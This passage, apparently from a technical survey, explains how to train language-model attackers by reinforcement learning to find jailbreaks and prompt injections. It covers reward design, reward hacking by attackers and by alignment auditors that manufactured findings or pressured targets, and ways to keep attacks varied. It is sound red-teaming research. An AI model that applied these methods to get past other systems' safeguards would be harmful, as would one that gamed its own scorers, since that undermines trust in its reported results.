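The reward can be a transformed version of the scorer's output. Perez and colleagues gave the attacker −log(1 − *p*), where *p* is the classifier's probability that a reply was offensive and log is the natural logarithm.

| Classifier's probability *p* | Reward if *p* is used directly | Reward −log(1 − *p*) |
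|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 4.61 |

Raising a reply's score from 0.9 to 0.99 adds only 0.09 to the plain probability but doubles the logarithmic reward. The logarithmic reward therefore favours attacks that sometimes get a flagrant reply over attacks that reliably get a fairly bad one. An attack that gets a reply scored at 0.99 half the time and a completely innocent one otherwise averages 2.30, the same as an attack that scores 0.9 every time. With the plain probability, the averages would be about 0.50 and 0.90.

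The logarithm also weakens the KL penalty. At *β* = 0.5, a reward capped at 1 lets training raise the probability of a perfect attack, relative to a message that scores zero, by a factor of about 7 at most. With the logarithmic reward, the factor is 10,000 for a message that always scores 0.99. The reward also has no ceiling, since a probability of 0.9999 gives a reward of 9.21. The attacker therefore gets the largest rewards for replies that the classifier is nearly certain are offensive, even when the classifier is wrong.

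On this scale, the fixed −3 penalty for an output without a question mark is as large as the reward for a reply scored at 0.95, so training strongly pushed the attacker to keep writing questions.

### Credit for near misses

A binary reward is easy to interpret, but when every attempt in a group fails, the rewards are all equal and a group-relative update has no learning signal. Partial credit lets the attacker learn from failed attempts by giving higher scores to those that come closer to success.

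*ContextLeak* (2026) rewards an attack in two stages. The attacker writes the name and description of a malicious tool, aiming to get an agent to select the tool and then pass it confidential material. The attacker earns 1 if the agent selects the tool, plus a further reward based on how much of the material the agent hands over. Rewarding selection steers the attacker toward a leak, because the agent must select the tool before passing it anything, but an attacker that never gets past selection still collects that part of the reward.

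Chen and colleagues keep the best attack found so far and ask GPT-4o-mini whether that attack or the new one is more likely to succeed. The probability it gives to the new attack becomes part of the reward, so two failed attacks can receive different rewards. However, GPT-4o-mini judges only the texts, not the target's reaction to them, so this part of the reward measures how promising an attack looks to another model. They adjust its weight during training so that it doesn't outweigh real successes.

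Their attacker, with only 1.5 billion parameters, succeeded in 58% of AgentDojo cases against Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 23.6% for the best of six fixed templates. Against GPT-5-nano, the rates were 11.5% and 1.6%. Part of the gap comes from the attacker having up to 260 attempts at each case, which the fixed templates did not have.

### A reward for each goal

Prompt injection may have no general scorer to supply the reward. A reply that urges the user to exercise every day is fine if the user asked about health, but it is a failure if the user asked about train times and a web page contained an instruction to promote exercise.

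In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI had a language model write the rewards. For each goal, the model writes an instruction (for example, to persuade the user to exercise daily) and a matching criterion ("urges daily exercise"). During training, a judge receives the target's reply and a yes-or-no question based on the criterion. The reward is the probability the judge assigns to "yes". Other reward terms favor attacks that are short, varied and close to an example.

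Trained attackers about the size of GPT-3.5 succeeded in 32% to 42% of prompt injection attempts against GPT-4 Turbo on goals held out from training. The untrained attacker succeeded in 2%. The same kind of generated criterion was used for both the reward and the final grade, so any errors the judge makes also affect these figures.

The method worked much less well for jailbreaks, where Beutel and colleagues averaged two scores, one for meeting the specific goal and one from OpenAI's general moderation classifier. The version that makes a single attempt per goal succeeded 89% of the time by the moderation score, but met the specific goal 15% of the time. The versions that make several attempts met it 3% of the time. The attackers had mostly learned to elicit any reply that violated the moderation policy, regardless of the goal they were given.

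Because the two success scores are averaged, a reply that fully violates the moderation policy but has nothing to do with the goal still earns 0.5. Multiplying the two scores would give it zero. Beutel and colleagues multiply the averaged success score by their other reward terms to stop the attacker from giving up on any of them, but they mention multiplying the two success scores only as an alternative that would change how the attacker learns.

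*Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) does multiply. Its judge gives three grades from 0 to 10, for how well the reply matches the attacker's intent (*a*), how harmful its content is (*c*) and how detailed it is (*d*). The reward is

*a* × (*c* + *d*) / 200

A reply graded 1 out of 10 for relevance and 10 for both harm and detail earns a reward of 0.1, whereas a simple average of the grades would give it 0.7. But the harm and detail grades are still added together, so a completely harmless reply that is detailed and on the subject earns 0.5. Whether an attacker would exploit this depends on how often the target gives safe but thorough answers to the attacker's requests.

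### One goal or many

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) extends goal-specific rewards, aiming for an attacker that can pursue a goal described in plain English even if no good scorer for that goal existed during training. A large model, Qwen3-235B, wrote specific examples of each goal, ways to disguise the request, and five yes-or-no questions for judging the reply. The attacker was Qwen3-8B, a chat model whose refusals had not been removed. It trained on 36,220 prompts covering 15 goals, most of them kinds of abusive text.

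The researchers tried two reward schemes:

| Outcome | First scheme | Second scheme |
|---|---|---|
| No attack could be extracted from the output | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| Well-formed attack that failed | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Well-formed attack that succeeded | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The first scheme rewards a well-formed failure and the second penalises a malformed output, but this makes little difference in a group-relative update, because subtracting the group's mean cancels any amount added to every reward. If a group contains one malformed output, one well-formed failure and one success, the standard calculation gives them advantages of about −0.93, −0.46 and 1.39 under the first scheme and −0.89, −0.51 and 1.40 under the second. If a group contains only two kinds of outcome, both schemes give the same advantages.

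In preliminary experiments with one goal at a time, Padmakumar and colleagues found little difference between the schemes. The second scheme did better on the validation set when they trained on many goals, but the arithmetic gives little reason to expect this, and some of the gap may be ordinary variation between runs. As a side effect of both schemes, a well-formed failure still scores above a malformed output when no attack in a group succeeds, so the attacker can spend its early training learning the format.

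The single-goal experiments also produced reward hacking. Their rewards came directly from the detectors in garak, an open-source tool for finding weaknesses in language models. The malware detector only checks whether the reply contains code, since whether code is malicious often depends on who runs it and why. The attacker learned to ask vaguely for a script with some security purpose, and it earned the full reward when the target replied with ordinary code. Attackers also learned to copy an example from their own instructions if nothing penalised copying.

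Padmakumar and colleagues found no significant reward hacking in the attacker trained on many goals, whose attacks were longer and more specific. They credit the detailed prompts and the variety of questions that the judge had to answer. That seems plausible, since a trick that works on one set of questions will often fail on another. But they changed both the scorer and the number of goals, so the experiments cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

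The attacker with the best validation results succeeded 85% of the time on the goals it had trained on, up from 34% before training, as judged by a language model using the generated questions. On new goals, such as malware and code that imports non-existent software packages, its success rate rose from 21% to 29%, as measured by garak's detectors, which it had not trained against. Another attacker, trained against a different target, reached 38% on them.

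The gain thus shrank from 51 percentage points to 8 when both the goals and the scorer changed. Some of the drop must be because the unfamiliar goals were harder. The detectors also missed malicious code in PowerShell and some in Python, and they counted as successes cases in which the target refused the actual request but supplied something related. For at least one goal, the success rate was zero because the attacker's instructions left out a detail that the detector looked for. A second scorer can therefore give a low score because it measures something slightly different from the first.

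### Wins for the wrong violation

Liu and colleagues turned to the reward itself after checking some of their attacker's wins by hand and finding that the reward overstated how often it had got past the guardrail. An apparent win can come from a guardrail that was offline, from a filter that lets everything through when it breaks down, or from a judge that misreads a refusal. They distinguish three properties that a reward needs:

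- **Informativeness.** The reward distinguishes stronger attacks from weaker ones.
- **Validity.** It reflects a verified outcome and not a fault in the testing equipment.
- **Goal integrity.** The attacker achieved the goal it was given, rather than causing some other violation.

In their example of the third, the attacker's goal is to get a recipe for chocolate cake, and the target replies with somebody's email address and phone number. This is a real failure by the target, but the attacker should get no reward for it towards the recipe goal.

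In Liu and colleagues' system, the scorer rates how well the target complied with its policy, from 0 to 1, and a rating below 0.25 counts as a break. The reward is 1 minus the rating. If the target returns nothing or the scorer's output is unreadable, the episode gets a placeholder rating of 1, so a fault can't count as a break. The episode is also left out of training. Otherwise, the attacker would get a reward of 0 and learn to avoid an attack just because the network failed while the target was answering.

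In one of their tasks, the attacker must write a text that contains a given piece of personal data in a form that a detector will miss. This task is especially easy to game, because the attacker can get past the detector by omitting the data or changing a digit. The reward therefore requires the exact value to be present, but a strict match would also reject valid attacks that disguise the value with unusual characters.

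Liu and colleagues compared several ways to check whether a text contains the value, using 800 of the attacker's texts. A program that read an image of the text and matched the characters missed the value in 19% of the texts that contained it. Jev, a commercial model that returns decisions instead of prose, missed it in 3% and wrongly reported it in 2.5% of the texts that didn't contain it. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 was nearly as accurate as Jev but took 3.6 seconds per check, compared with 0.18 seconds for Jev.

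They then tested possible replacements for Opus 4.8 as the judge of whether a reply broke the intended policy. They used Opus's past verdicts as the reference labels. *Recall* is the share of the breaks flagged by Opus that the replacement also flagged.

| Model | Agreement with Opus 4.8 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 80.3% | 98.9% | 66.5% |
| Laya, as released | 52.7% | 26.3% | 66.5% |
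| Laya, trained on Opus's verdicts | 92.3% | 80.7% | 84.0% |
| CLM-8B | 69.3% | 66.8% | 90.0% |

The agreement column cannot rank the models, because their tests were not equally hard. Laya, a small open-weight model with 421 million parameters, has the highest agreement with Opus, at 92.3%, but its test was easier. The three figures in each row imply that breaks made up about 57% of the replies that Jev and CLM-8B scored, and only about 21% of those that Laya scored. A model that never reported a break would therefore have agreed with Opus on about 79% of the replies Laya scored and 43% of those Jev scored.

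Agreement with Opus is also the wrong standard if Opus makes mistakes. Liu and colleagues found 274 replies that Opus had counted as breaks although its written explanations suggested that some other violation had occurred. One of the researchers read them all and confirmed that the attacker had not achieved its goal in any of them. Jev rejected 223 of these replies, or 81%, whereas it rejects about a third of all the breaks that Opus reports. A judge that rejected everything would have scored 100%, so the 81% has to be read alongside Jev's recall.

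This shows that a strong general model can reward an attacker for the wrong violation. It can't be used to estimate how often that happens, because the researchers deliberately looked for suspicious cases and only one person reviewed them. They did not test Laya or CLM-8B this way, or train an attacker with any of the replacement judges, so it is still unknown whether a better judge leads to a better attacker.

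### Comparing two attempts

A judge that scores one attempt at a time must apply a fixed standard, and an attacker can learn what satisfies it. The alternative is to have the judge pick the better of two attempts.

In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) tested both on a closely related problem. They trained Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 as an auditor, a language model that questions another model over many turns to find out whether it behaves badly. They planted hidden behaviours in the target models' system prompts for the auditor to find.

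They first tried two rewards that scored each investigation separately. One measured how concerning the findings about a production model were, and the other was a binary reward on targets with a planted behaviour. The auditors learned to hack both by manufacturing alarming findings or announcing conclusions they had not established. The auditor trained on the binary reward became aggressive and manipulative, while the one rewarded for concerning findings tended to pressure its target into confessing.

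Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same target in the same scenario. This reward held up better, probably in part because a trick that both investigations use gives neither an advantage. An auditor that discovers a new trick could still win with it.

Comparison alone did not prevent false accusations. If every target in training has a planted behaviour, an auditor that always reports misconduct is never wrong. Rosu and Wang had to mix in targets with no planted behaviour to keep false accusations rare. In their best version, such targets made up half of each batch. That auditor scored 99.6 for avoiding false accusations and 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for audit quality from the much larger Opus 4.6. It also learned to run controlled experiments, varying the scenario and comparing the target's answers, instead of pushing for a confession.

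The risk is somewhat different for attackers that seek jailbreaks, because a judge gives the verdict instead of the attacker. But a developer can easily add a test equivalent to a target with nothing to hide, by giving the judge harmless replies on sensitive subjects and counting how many it marks as failures.

### A second scorer and a human sample

None of these rewards is reliable enough to prove by itself that an attacker works. The practical remedy is to measure the finished attacker with a scorer that was not used to train it or to choose between versions of it. Padmakumar and colleagues used Qwen3-235B as the judge both to pick their best attacker and to measure its 85% success rate, so the figure from garak's detectors is more independent.

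The second scorer should also use a different method from the first. Two language-model judges may both be misled by the same confident tone, whereas a check on the target's actions does not depend on tone. If the success rate rises steadily on the training scorer but stalls on the second, the attacker has probably begun to exploit the training scorer.

People then need to read a sample. Guo and colleagues trained their attacker on a classifier's scores and tested it with GPT-4o as a separate judge. They also had people check the results, who largely agreed with the automatic scores. A random sample of wins estimates the scorer's precision. If readers confirm 80 wins out of 100, the true share is likely within about 8 percentage points of 80%. Readers also need a sample of losses, because reading only the wins will never reveal a weakness that the scorer missed. As in the *SynChain* audit,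 the readers should not know what the scorer decided.

For some goals, an ordinary reader can't judge whether the attack succeeded. Padmakumar and colleagues found replies in which the target claimed to have left out the malicious part of a program and supplied the rest. They concluded that it takes a security expert to judge whether the remainder was dangerous.

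## Keeping the attacks varied and readable

Even with a perfect scorer, an attacker that maximises expected reward does best by repeating its most successful attack, as the toy attacker did with its question about flags. If two attacks tie, any mixture of them earns the same reward, so the attacker gains nothing by keeping both.

Training also tends to favor one attack over others that work equally well. In the simplest kind of policy, each possible attack has its own adjustable score, and the average update to that score equals the attack's probability times its advantage. Suppose two attacks work equally well, and the attacker sends one 60% of the time and the other 20%. The first gets three times the increase only because the attacker tries it more often, and this widens the gap before the next update. A language model has no separate score for each message, but much the same feedback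 occurs. Researchers call the result *mode collapse*, after "mode", the statistical term for a peak in a distribution. For example, the attacker that Perez and colleagues trained with the weakest penalty ended up rewording one hypothetical question.

In many uses of reinforcement learning, settling on one successful output does no harm, since a chess program needs only one good move. But a red team wants to find many different failures. If 10,000 successful attacks all reword one question, the developer has learned about one weakness, and training the target to refuse them may leave every other weakness in place.

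### Measuring variety

Three common kinds of variety measure compare attacks by wording, meaning or topic. Self-BLEU compares wording by counting how many of an attack's short runs of words, often two to five words long, also occur in the other attacks. Embedding distance compares meaning. A sentence encoder turns each text into a vector of numbers, called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings get embeddings that point in similar directions. The distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, so it is 0 when they point the same way. Topic coverage depends on the kind of harm each attack is meant to elicit. Yun and colleagues sort attacks into a safety classifier's categories and set the distance between two attacks to 0 if they share a category and 1 otherwise.

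These measures can give very different results for the same pair of questions. The toy attacker might generate the paraphrases "What colour is the flag of France?" and "Tell me which colours the French banner has." They share no two-word sequence, so Self-BLEU scores them as completely different, but a sentence encoder would place them close together and a topic classifier would put them in the same category. "What colour is the soil of France?" is about a different subject from the first question, but four of the six word pairs match, so Self-BLEU scores those two as near copies.

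The same thing happens with real attacks. Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *RedTopic*, took attacks from a public collection and grouped them by template (the frame around the harmful request) and by topic. Their topic measure is the distance between embeddings taken from Llama Guard, a language model that Meta trained to classify unsafe text. In this table, higher scores mean more variety:

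| Attacks compared | Wording | Sentence embedding | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| One template, many topics | 0.01–0.04 | 0.21–0.27 | 0.11–0.15 |
| Many templates, one topic | 0.03–0.09 | 0.26–0.50 | 0.03–0.05 |
| Many templates, many topics | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.16 |

Diversity scores based on sentence embeddings usually rise more when the template changes than when the topic does, but someone who wants to know which harms a target will assist with needs a measure that responds more to topic. The topic measure does this, but only with the right classifier. When Ding and colleagues tried two other safety classifiers, the scores for one topic overlapped with the scores for many under both.

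None of these measures accounts for success, so an untrained attacker can score very high on diversity while nearly everything it writes fails. Ding and colleagues therefore add up the diversity scores of only the successful attacks and divide by the number of attempts. This equals the success rate times the average diversity of the successes. An attacker that succeeds 80% of the time with an average topic distance of 0.02 scores 0.016, and one that succeeds 30% of the time with an average distance of 0.14 scores 0.042. The score adds up distances rather than counting vulnerabilities, although Ding and colleagues describe it as the number of distinct vulnerabilities found per 100 attempts.

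### Bonuses for randomness and novelty

In *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) give two reasons why a stronger KL penalty, the obvious remedy for collapse, falls short. First, it pulls the attacker towards its reference model, so if the reference model is a poor attacker, the trained attacker will be too. Second, neither the reward nor the penalty depends on what the attacker has already tried, so it can remain fairly random and still repeat old attacks.

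They add two kinds of bonus to the usual objective:

maximise E[*r*] − *β* × KL(*π* ‖ *π*<sub>ref</sub>) + *λ*<sub>E</sub> × *H*(*π*) + *λ*<sub>1</sub> × *B*<sub>wording</sub> + *λ*<sub>2</sub> × *B*<sub>meaning</sub>

*H*(*π*) is the policy's entropy, the average of −log *π*(*x*), which is larger when the policy spreads its probability more evenly. *B*<sub>wording</sub> is minus the attack's Self-BLEU score against everything the attacker has written during training, and *B*<sub>meaning</sub> is minus its embedding similarity to the same texts. These novelty bonuses shrink each time the attacker repeats itself, until a different attack earns a higher reward.

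The entropy bonus mainly weakens the tie to the reference model. Without the novelty bonuses, the ideal policy is

*π*\*(*x*) ∝ *π*<sub>ref</sub>(*x*)<sup>*β*/(*β* + *λ*<sub>E</sub>)</sup> × exp(*R*(*x*) / (*β* + *λ*<sub>E</sub>))

where *R*(*x*) is again the average reward for message *x*. Hong and colleagues set *β* to 0.001 and *λ*<sub>E</sub> to 0.01, which makes the first exponent 1/11. If the reference model writes one attack a million times less often than another, its handicap under the ideal policy is only a factor of about 3.5. But the policy still concentrates heavily on the best attacks, since an advantage of 0.05 in average reward makes an attack about 94 times as likely.

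This agrees with their separate tests of the bonuses. The entropy bonus slightly increased the distance between embeddings and had no effect on Self-BLEU, while the novelty bonuses increased variety much more clearly. The wording bonus on its own also made the attacks more varied in meaning.

Their attacker was GPT-2, a 2019 model with 137 million parameters. Against a target that continued film reviews, the full method succeeded about as often as plain reinforcement learning and produced much more varied attacks. Against two models trained to follow instructions, it also succeeded more often, probably because successful attacks were harder to find there and the extra exploration helped. No value of *β* matched the full method on both success and variety. Raising the sampling temperature, which flattens the attacker's token probabilities, didn't match its variety either. Hong and colleagues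 also tested a reward for drawing varied replies from the target. With that reward, the attacker repeated the same few questions, because a single question can get many different replies.

Hong and colleagues' most striking result is less convincing. They report 196 attacks that drew toxic replies from Llama 2-7B's chat version, whose developers had measured a toxicity rate of 0% on a standard test. But the four replies they highlight are odd rather than toxic. One, which the classifier scored at 94% toxic, tells the questioner that a language model can't become a doctor. Another denies that college football is a real activity. A novelty bonus pushes the attacker towards unusual inputs, and unfamiliar replies may expose mistakes in the scorer as readily as failures in the target. Hong and colleagues also had 16 people make 100 attempts on the same model, and none got a reply that scored above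 50%. If many of the automated successes are false alarms, this comparison is weak evidence that the automated attacker outperformed the people.

### Varied goals, then varied attempts

A curiosity-driven attacker has to find a subject and a way to attack it at the same time. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel and colleagues separate these tasks by having a language model supply the goals, which it invents or extracts from an existing collection of human attacks. Supplying goals is easy because they only have to differ from one another, not work as attacks. The attacker receives each goal with one example attack, and part of its reward is how similar its own attack is to the example. Because the examples differ from goal to goal, this reward keeps the attacks varied.

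The attackers still used the same few tactics for every goal, such as asking for a satirical article. Beutel and colleagues therefore extended each episode to five attempts at one goal. The attacker sees its earlier attempts and how they did, and from the second attempt onwards it earns a reward for trying something different:

*R*<sub>div</sub> = 1 − max<sub>*t* < *T*</sub> sim(*s*(*x*<sub>*t*</sub>), *s*(*x*<sub>*T*</sub>))

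Here *x*<sub>*T*</sub> is the new attempt, the *x*<sub>*t*</sub> are the earlier ones, and sim is the cosine similarity. Taking the maximum means the new attempt has to differ from every earlier one. Beutel and colleagues use the function *s* to remove the subject matter from an attack's embedding. It subtracts the part of the embedding that lies in the directions spanned by the embeddings of the example attacks. What remains should mostly reflect style.

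An attacker can also make its attempts differ by padding them with irrelevant text, so Beutel and colleagues added a penalty for length. They trained each version three times. These are the results for jailbreaks against GPT-4 Turbo, with the moderation classifier judging success:

| Method | Overall diversity | Style diversity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained attacker with one example | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
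| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% ± 5 |
| Curiosity bonuses | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% ± 42 |
| Goals and examples, one attempt | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% ± 5 |
| Several attempts, overall diversity rewarded | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% ± 9 |
| Several attempts, style diversity rewarded | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% ± 13 |

Goals and examples produced most of the gain in overall diversity and barely lowered the success rate. The examples contributed more than the goal-specific rewards, which had little effect on the attackers. Rewarding varied style further increased stylistic diversity but lowered the success rate.

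The evidence is weaker for prompt injection. Overall diversity was between 0.20 and 0.23 for every method, including the untrained attacker. The style reward gave a style diversity of 0.62 ± 0.06, compared with 0.56 ± 0.15 for an attacker trained to make one attempt. With three runs each, that difference could easily be due to chance. However, the attacks became more varied from one attempt to the next, which didn't happen with attackers trained to make only one.

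The curiosity result is evidence that a diversity bonus can destabilise training. Success averaged 69% with a spread of 42 points, which could come from two runs near 93% and one near 20%. It was high on the first attempt of each episode and then dropped. Human readers also found the attacks fairly uniform, despite the improved diversity scores. The failure may reflect the tuning more than the idea, because a rival team implemented the method on a new target, and Hong and colleagues had warned that the novelty weights may need tuning for each model and task. But a developer who adopts the method would face the same tuning problem. Beutel and colleagues report that their own method also varies a lot between runs and is sensitive to the details of the reward.

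### Sampling in proportion to reward

Bonuses counteract an objective that favours collapse. Another approach changes the objective so that the attacker sends each attack with a probability proportional to its reward. In the toy example, questions about sleep, gardens and flags succeed 5%, 50% and 90% of the time, so a proportional policy would send them about 3%, 34% and 62% of the time. Its expected reward is 0.73, below the maximum of 0.90, but it keeps asking about gardens.

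Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, learn to sample in this way. Lee and colleagues applied them to red teaming, and Yun and colleagues describe the method and build on it. Each attack has a weight

*W*(*x*) = *π*<sub>ref</sub>(*x*) × exp(*R*(*x*) / *β*)

and training reduces the loss

(log *π*(*x*) + log *Z* − log *W*(*x*))²

where *Z* is a learned number that scales the weights so that they add up to 1. Suppose an attack should have a probability of 10% and the policy gives it 20%. The loss is (log 2)², or about 0.48, and it would be the same if the policy gave the attack 5%. Overusing a successful attack is therefore as much of an error as neglecting it.

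These weights describe the same ideal policy as ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but the training method is different. Ordinary policy-gradient methods learn from attacks that the current attacker writes, so an attack drops out of training once the attacker stops writing it. The trainer can calculate the squared loss for any attack, including a stored one, and so can keep replaying rare successes.

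A store of past attacks can hold only what the attacker has found, though. Yun and colleagues found that GFlowNet attackers still concentrated on easy targets. The three sample attacks they show from one such attacker all ask, in different words, for ways to find out where somebody lives. Embedding distance suggested that this attacker's attacks were reasonably varied overall, but the safety classifier put all three samples in one category, privacy.

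### Retraining the target so that old attacks stop paying

Yun and colleagues' method, *Active Attacks*, changes the target instead of adding to the attacker's reward. After the attacker has trained for a while, the researchers train the target to refuse the successful attacks collected so far. They then reset the attacker to its original weights, empty its store of past attacks and begin again. Attacks that used to work now earn little reward, so the new attacker has to find different ones. A separate archive keeps the successful attacks from every round.

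To compare methods, Yun and colleagues collected 1,024 attacks from each, trained fresh copies of four small open-weight models to refuse them, and then attacked those copies with every method. On average, the untrained targets resisted 40% of attacks. Training on attacks from plain reinforcement learning raised this to 81%, and training on attacks from a version with a novelty bonus raised it to 83%. The difference between those two results is within the variation between runs. GFlowNet attacks raised resistance to 91%, and Active Attacks raised it to 99.7%.

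The direct comparison between the last two is more informative. Attacks from the new method succeeded 31% of the time against a target trained on GFlowNet attacks, while GFlowNet attacks succeeded 0.07% of the time against a target trained on the new method's attacks. Yun and colleagues present this as a gain of more than 400 times, but the ratio is that large mostly because 0.07% is so close to zero. The 31% is enough to show that the older method had missed many effective attacks. The extra rounds of target training added only 78 minutes to a run of about 22.5 hours, and variety stopped increasing after five rounds.

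Some of the prompts found in later rounds barely qualify as attacks. Two of the published examples are questions about whether it is wrong to want to hurt people or to dislike someone of a different race. A target that learns to refuse such questions may become prone to *over-refusal*, or declining harmless requests. The retrained target did about as well as the original on six general tests of knowledge and reasoning, but those tests don't measure over-refusal.

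Active Attacks both retrains the target and restarts the attacker. Two experiments with an attacker that never restarts suggest that retraining the target is not enough to keep attacks varied, at least in small amounts. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker rewarded only for success, and updated the target after every two attacker updates. The attacker's *diversity retention* is the average embedding distance between its attacks on the same goal, divided by the same figure for the untrained attacker.

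Retention first rose to 1.41 and 1.66 in two of the three runs, but after 24 attacker updates it was between 0.61 and 0.63 in all three. Over the same period, the share of goals on which the first attack succeeded rose from almost zero to between 58% and 85%. Attacks that framed the request as fiction or a hypothetical grew from 14% of successes in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. The attacks also grew longer, and longer attacks tend to have more similar embeddings, but retention was still only about 0.7 when Tava compared attacks of similar length. Tava decided when to stop training after seeing interim results, which may make the final figures look more certain than they are.

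A follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), compares this set-up with a frozen target and with a slower-learning attacker:

| Run | Retention after 12 updates | Retention after 24 updates | Successful attacks after 24 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target updated | 0.891 | 0.552 | 84% |
| Target frozen | 0.496 | 0.519 | 67% |
| Target updated, attacker at half the learning rate | 0.995 | 0.705 | 53% |

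Retention fell below 0.75 at update 10 with the frozen target and at update 16 with the updated one, but the two runs ended at nearly the same level. Updating the target seems to have delayed the narrowing without preventing it. Halving the attacker's learning rate delayed it further, though that attacker also succeeded less often.

The size of the delay is uncertain because each set-up ran only once. The first two runs had identical settings until the first target update, yet their retention differed by 0.16 by then. The frozen-target run also made one very large early update to the attacker, which may have started the narrowing sooner. Each target update took only about 12 optimiser steps, so the result doesn't rule out that the heavier retraining in Active Attacks works.

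The records also suggest that rewarding only success narrows the attacks by drawing the attacker towards whatever cluster is already working. From the first update onwards, successful attacks were more similar to each other than attacks overall were. An attack was also 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed if the most similar earlier attack had succeeded, and this advantage was about the same for frozen and updated targets. By the last few updates, more than 80% of the attacks in the frozen-target run opened with the same four words. A measure based on three-word sequences did not detect this narrowing, staying within 4% of its starting value while the distance between embeddings halved. No person checked the judge's verdicts, so the attacker may have been converging on a quirk of the judge instead of a weakness in the target.

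### Rewarding new topics

An attacker rewarded for varied wording or embeddings can still keep returning to one subject. Ding and colleagues found that an earlier attacker rewarded this way kept writing about assassins, whatever the context. It scored almost the same as their own attacker, RedTopic, on wording diversity (0.21 versus 0.22) but much lower on topic diversity (0.01 versus 0.14).

RedTopic starts each episode with an ordinary piece of text, such as a Reddit post, and the attacker writes an attack connected to it. The topic reward is 1 minus the average similarity between the new attack and its *k* nearest neighbours among the other attacks. Similarity is measured with the Llama Guard embeddings, which cover both the attack and the target's reply.

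Ding and colleagues combine the rewards for success and topic diversity by their harmonic mean, 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*), to keep the attacker from neglecting either. An attack that scores 0.9 for success and 0.1 for topic diversity has an ordinary average of 0.5 but a harmonic mean of 0.18, while one that scores 0.5 on both gets 0.5 either way. They then take the harmonic mean of this result and a score for how well the reply fits the starting text, and reduce the reward if wording and embedding diversity together fall below a threshold.

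Over 10,240 attempts per target, RedTopic scored about 50% higher than earlier methods on the combined measure of success and topic diversity. This comparison favours RedTopic, since it was trained on the same topic measure and the other methods were not. Its successes were also spread more evenly over 12 standard harm categories, which is a somewhat more independent check. Their entropy was 21% higher, the best result among the attackers that choose their own topics.

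Ding and colleagues also found that, without the harmonic mean, the diversity scores outweighed the signals for success and readability. Proximal policy optimisation, the standard algorithm they started from, tended to settle early on whichever rewards were easiest to earn, so the outcome depended on where a run first settled. They got steadier results by calculating and scaling the advantage for each reward separately before combining the advantages.

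### Readable attacks

Rewarding novelty makes it harder to keep attacks readable, because random characters are the easiest way to write something new. Hong and colleagues therefore use a detector to estimate the probability that an attack is gibberish, and subtract that probability from the reward. RedTopic uses the same detector. The KL penalty also discourages gibberish.

Developers want readable attacks because these resemble what real users might type. Beutel and colleagues value short, simple attacks because people are more likely to come across them. They contrast these with strings found by a search that uses the target's gradients. Such strings often look like nothing a person would write. Readable attacks also make the target easier to fix, because a developer can understand the request and see why the target failed. Training the target on these attacks may help with similar requests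 from users.

A gibberish detector only roughly captures this. Hong and colleagues found that attackers could easily avoid its penalty, yet one of their attackers learned to send unfinished sentences, because the target tended to complete them instead of treating them as instructions. The detector can also penalise realistic inputs, because it counts sentences with grammatical errors as mild gibberish, and people often write such sentences, especially in a second language.

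Requiring fluency can also hide weaknesses, because people who want to break a model can send misspelled words, encoded text or a string copied from a research paper. In Tava's first experiment, which had a KL penalty but no gibberish detector, only 0.1% of the successful attacks in the last three updates disguised the request with methods such as encoding or misspelling. The attacker may hardly have tried these methods, so the low figure doesn't show that they fail. The risk of missing a weakness is greater for prompt injection, where the instruction may sit in a part of a web page that no person reads and has to make sense only to the target. A developer who trains an attacker to be fluent therefore needs a separate search, without the fluency terms, to find out how the target handles text that isn't fluent.

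## How much access to the target the attacker needs

Searches that turn up strings no person would write often use the target's gradients, which only someone with the target's weights can calculate. Training an attacker by reinforcement learning doesn't require those gradients. In the founding experiment, Perez and colleagues needed only the target's replies and a score for each one. They did not assume that they could see inside the target and the classifier or take gradients through them. Deeper access can still help by making the reward more informative and the search more efficient.

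### Why replies are enough

Training has to work out how a small change to the attacker's weights, *θ*, would change the expected reward. When an episode is one message and one reply, the expected reward is

*J*(*θ*) = Σ<sub>*x*</sub> *π*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*x*) × *R*(*x*)

Here *π*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*x*) is the probability that the attacker writes message *x*, *R*(*x*) is the average reward over all the replies the target might give, and the sum runs over every possible message. The attacker's weights determine how often it sends each message, but they have no effect on how the target answers a message once it arrives. Only the first factor changes with *θ*, so the gradient, written ∇, is

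∇*J* = Σ<sub>*x*</sub> ∇*π*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*x*) × *R*(*x*)

There are far too many messages to add up this sum. But calculus gives ∇log *π* = ∇*π* / *π*, so *π* × ∇log *π* can take the place of ∇*π*:

∇*J* = Σ<sub>*x*</sub> *π*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*x*) × *R*(*x*) × ∇log *π*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*x*) = E[*r* × ∇log *π*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*x*)]

The right-hand side is an average over episodes, which the trainer can estimate from a sample. The attacker writes a message, the target replies and the scorer returns *r*. The trainer then multiplies *r* by the gradient of the log-probability the attacker gave its message. The formula contains no other gradient, and the target affects the result only through *r*. The target can therefore be a commercial product that is accessible only through an interface, and the scorer can be anything that returns a number, even a person.

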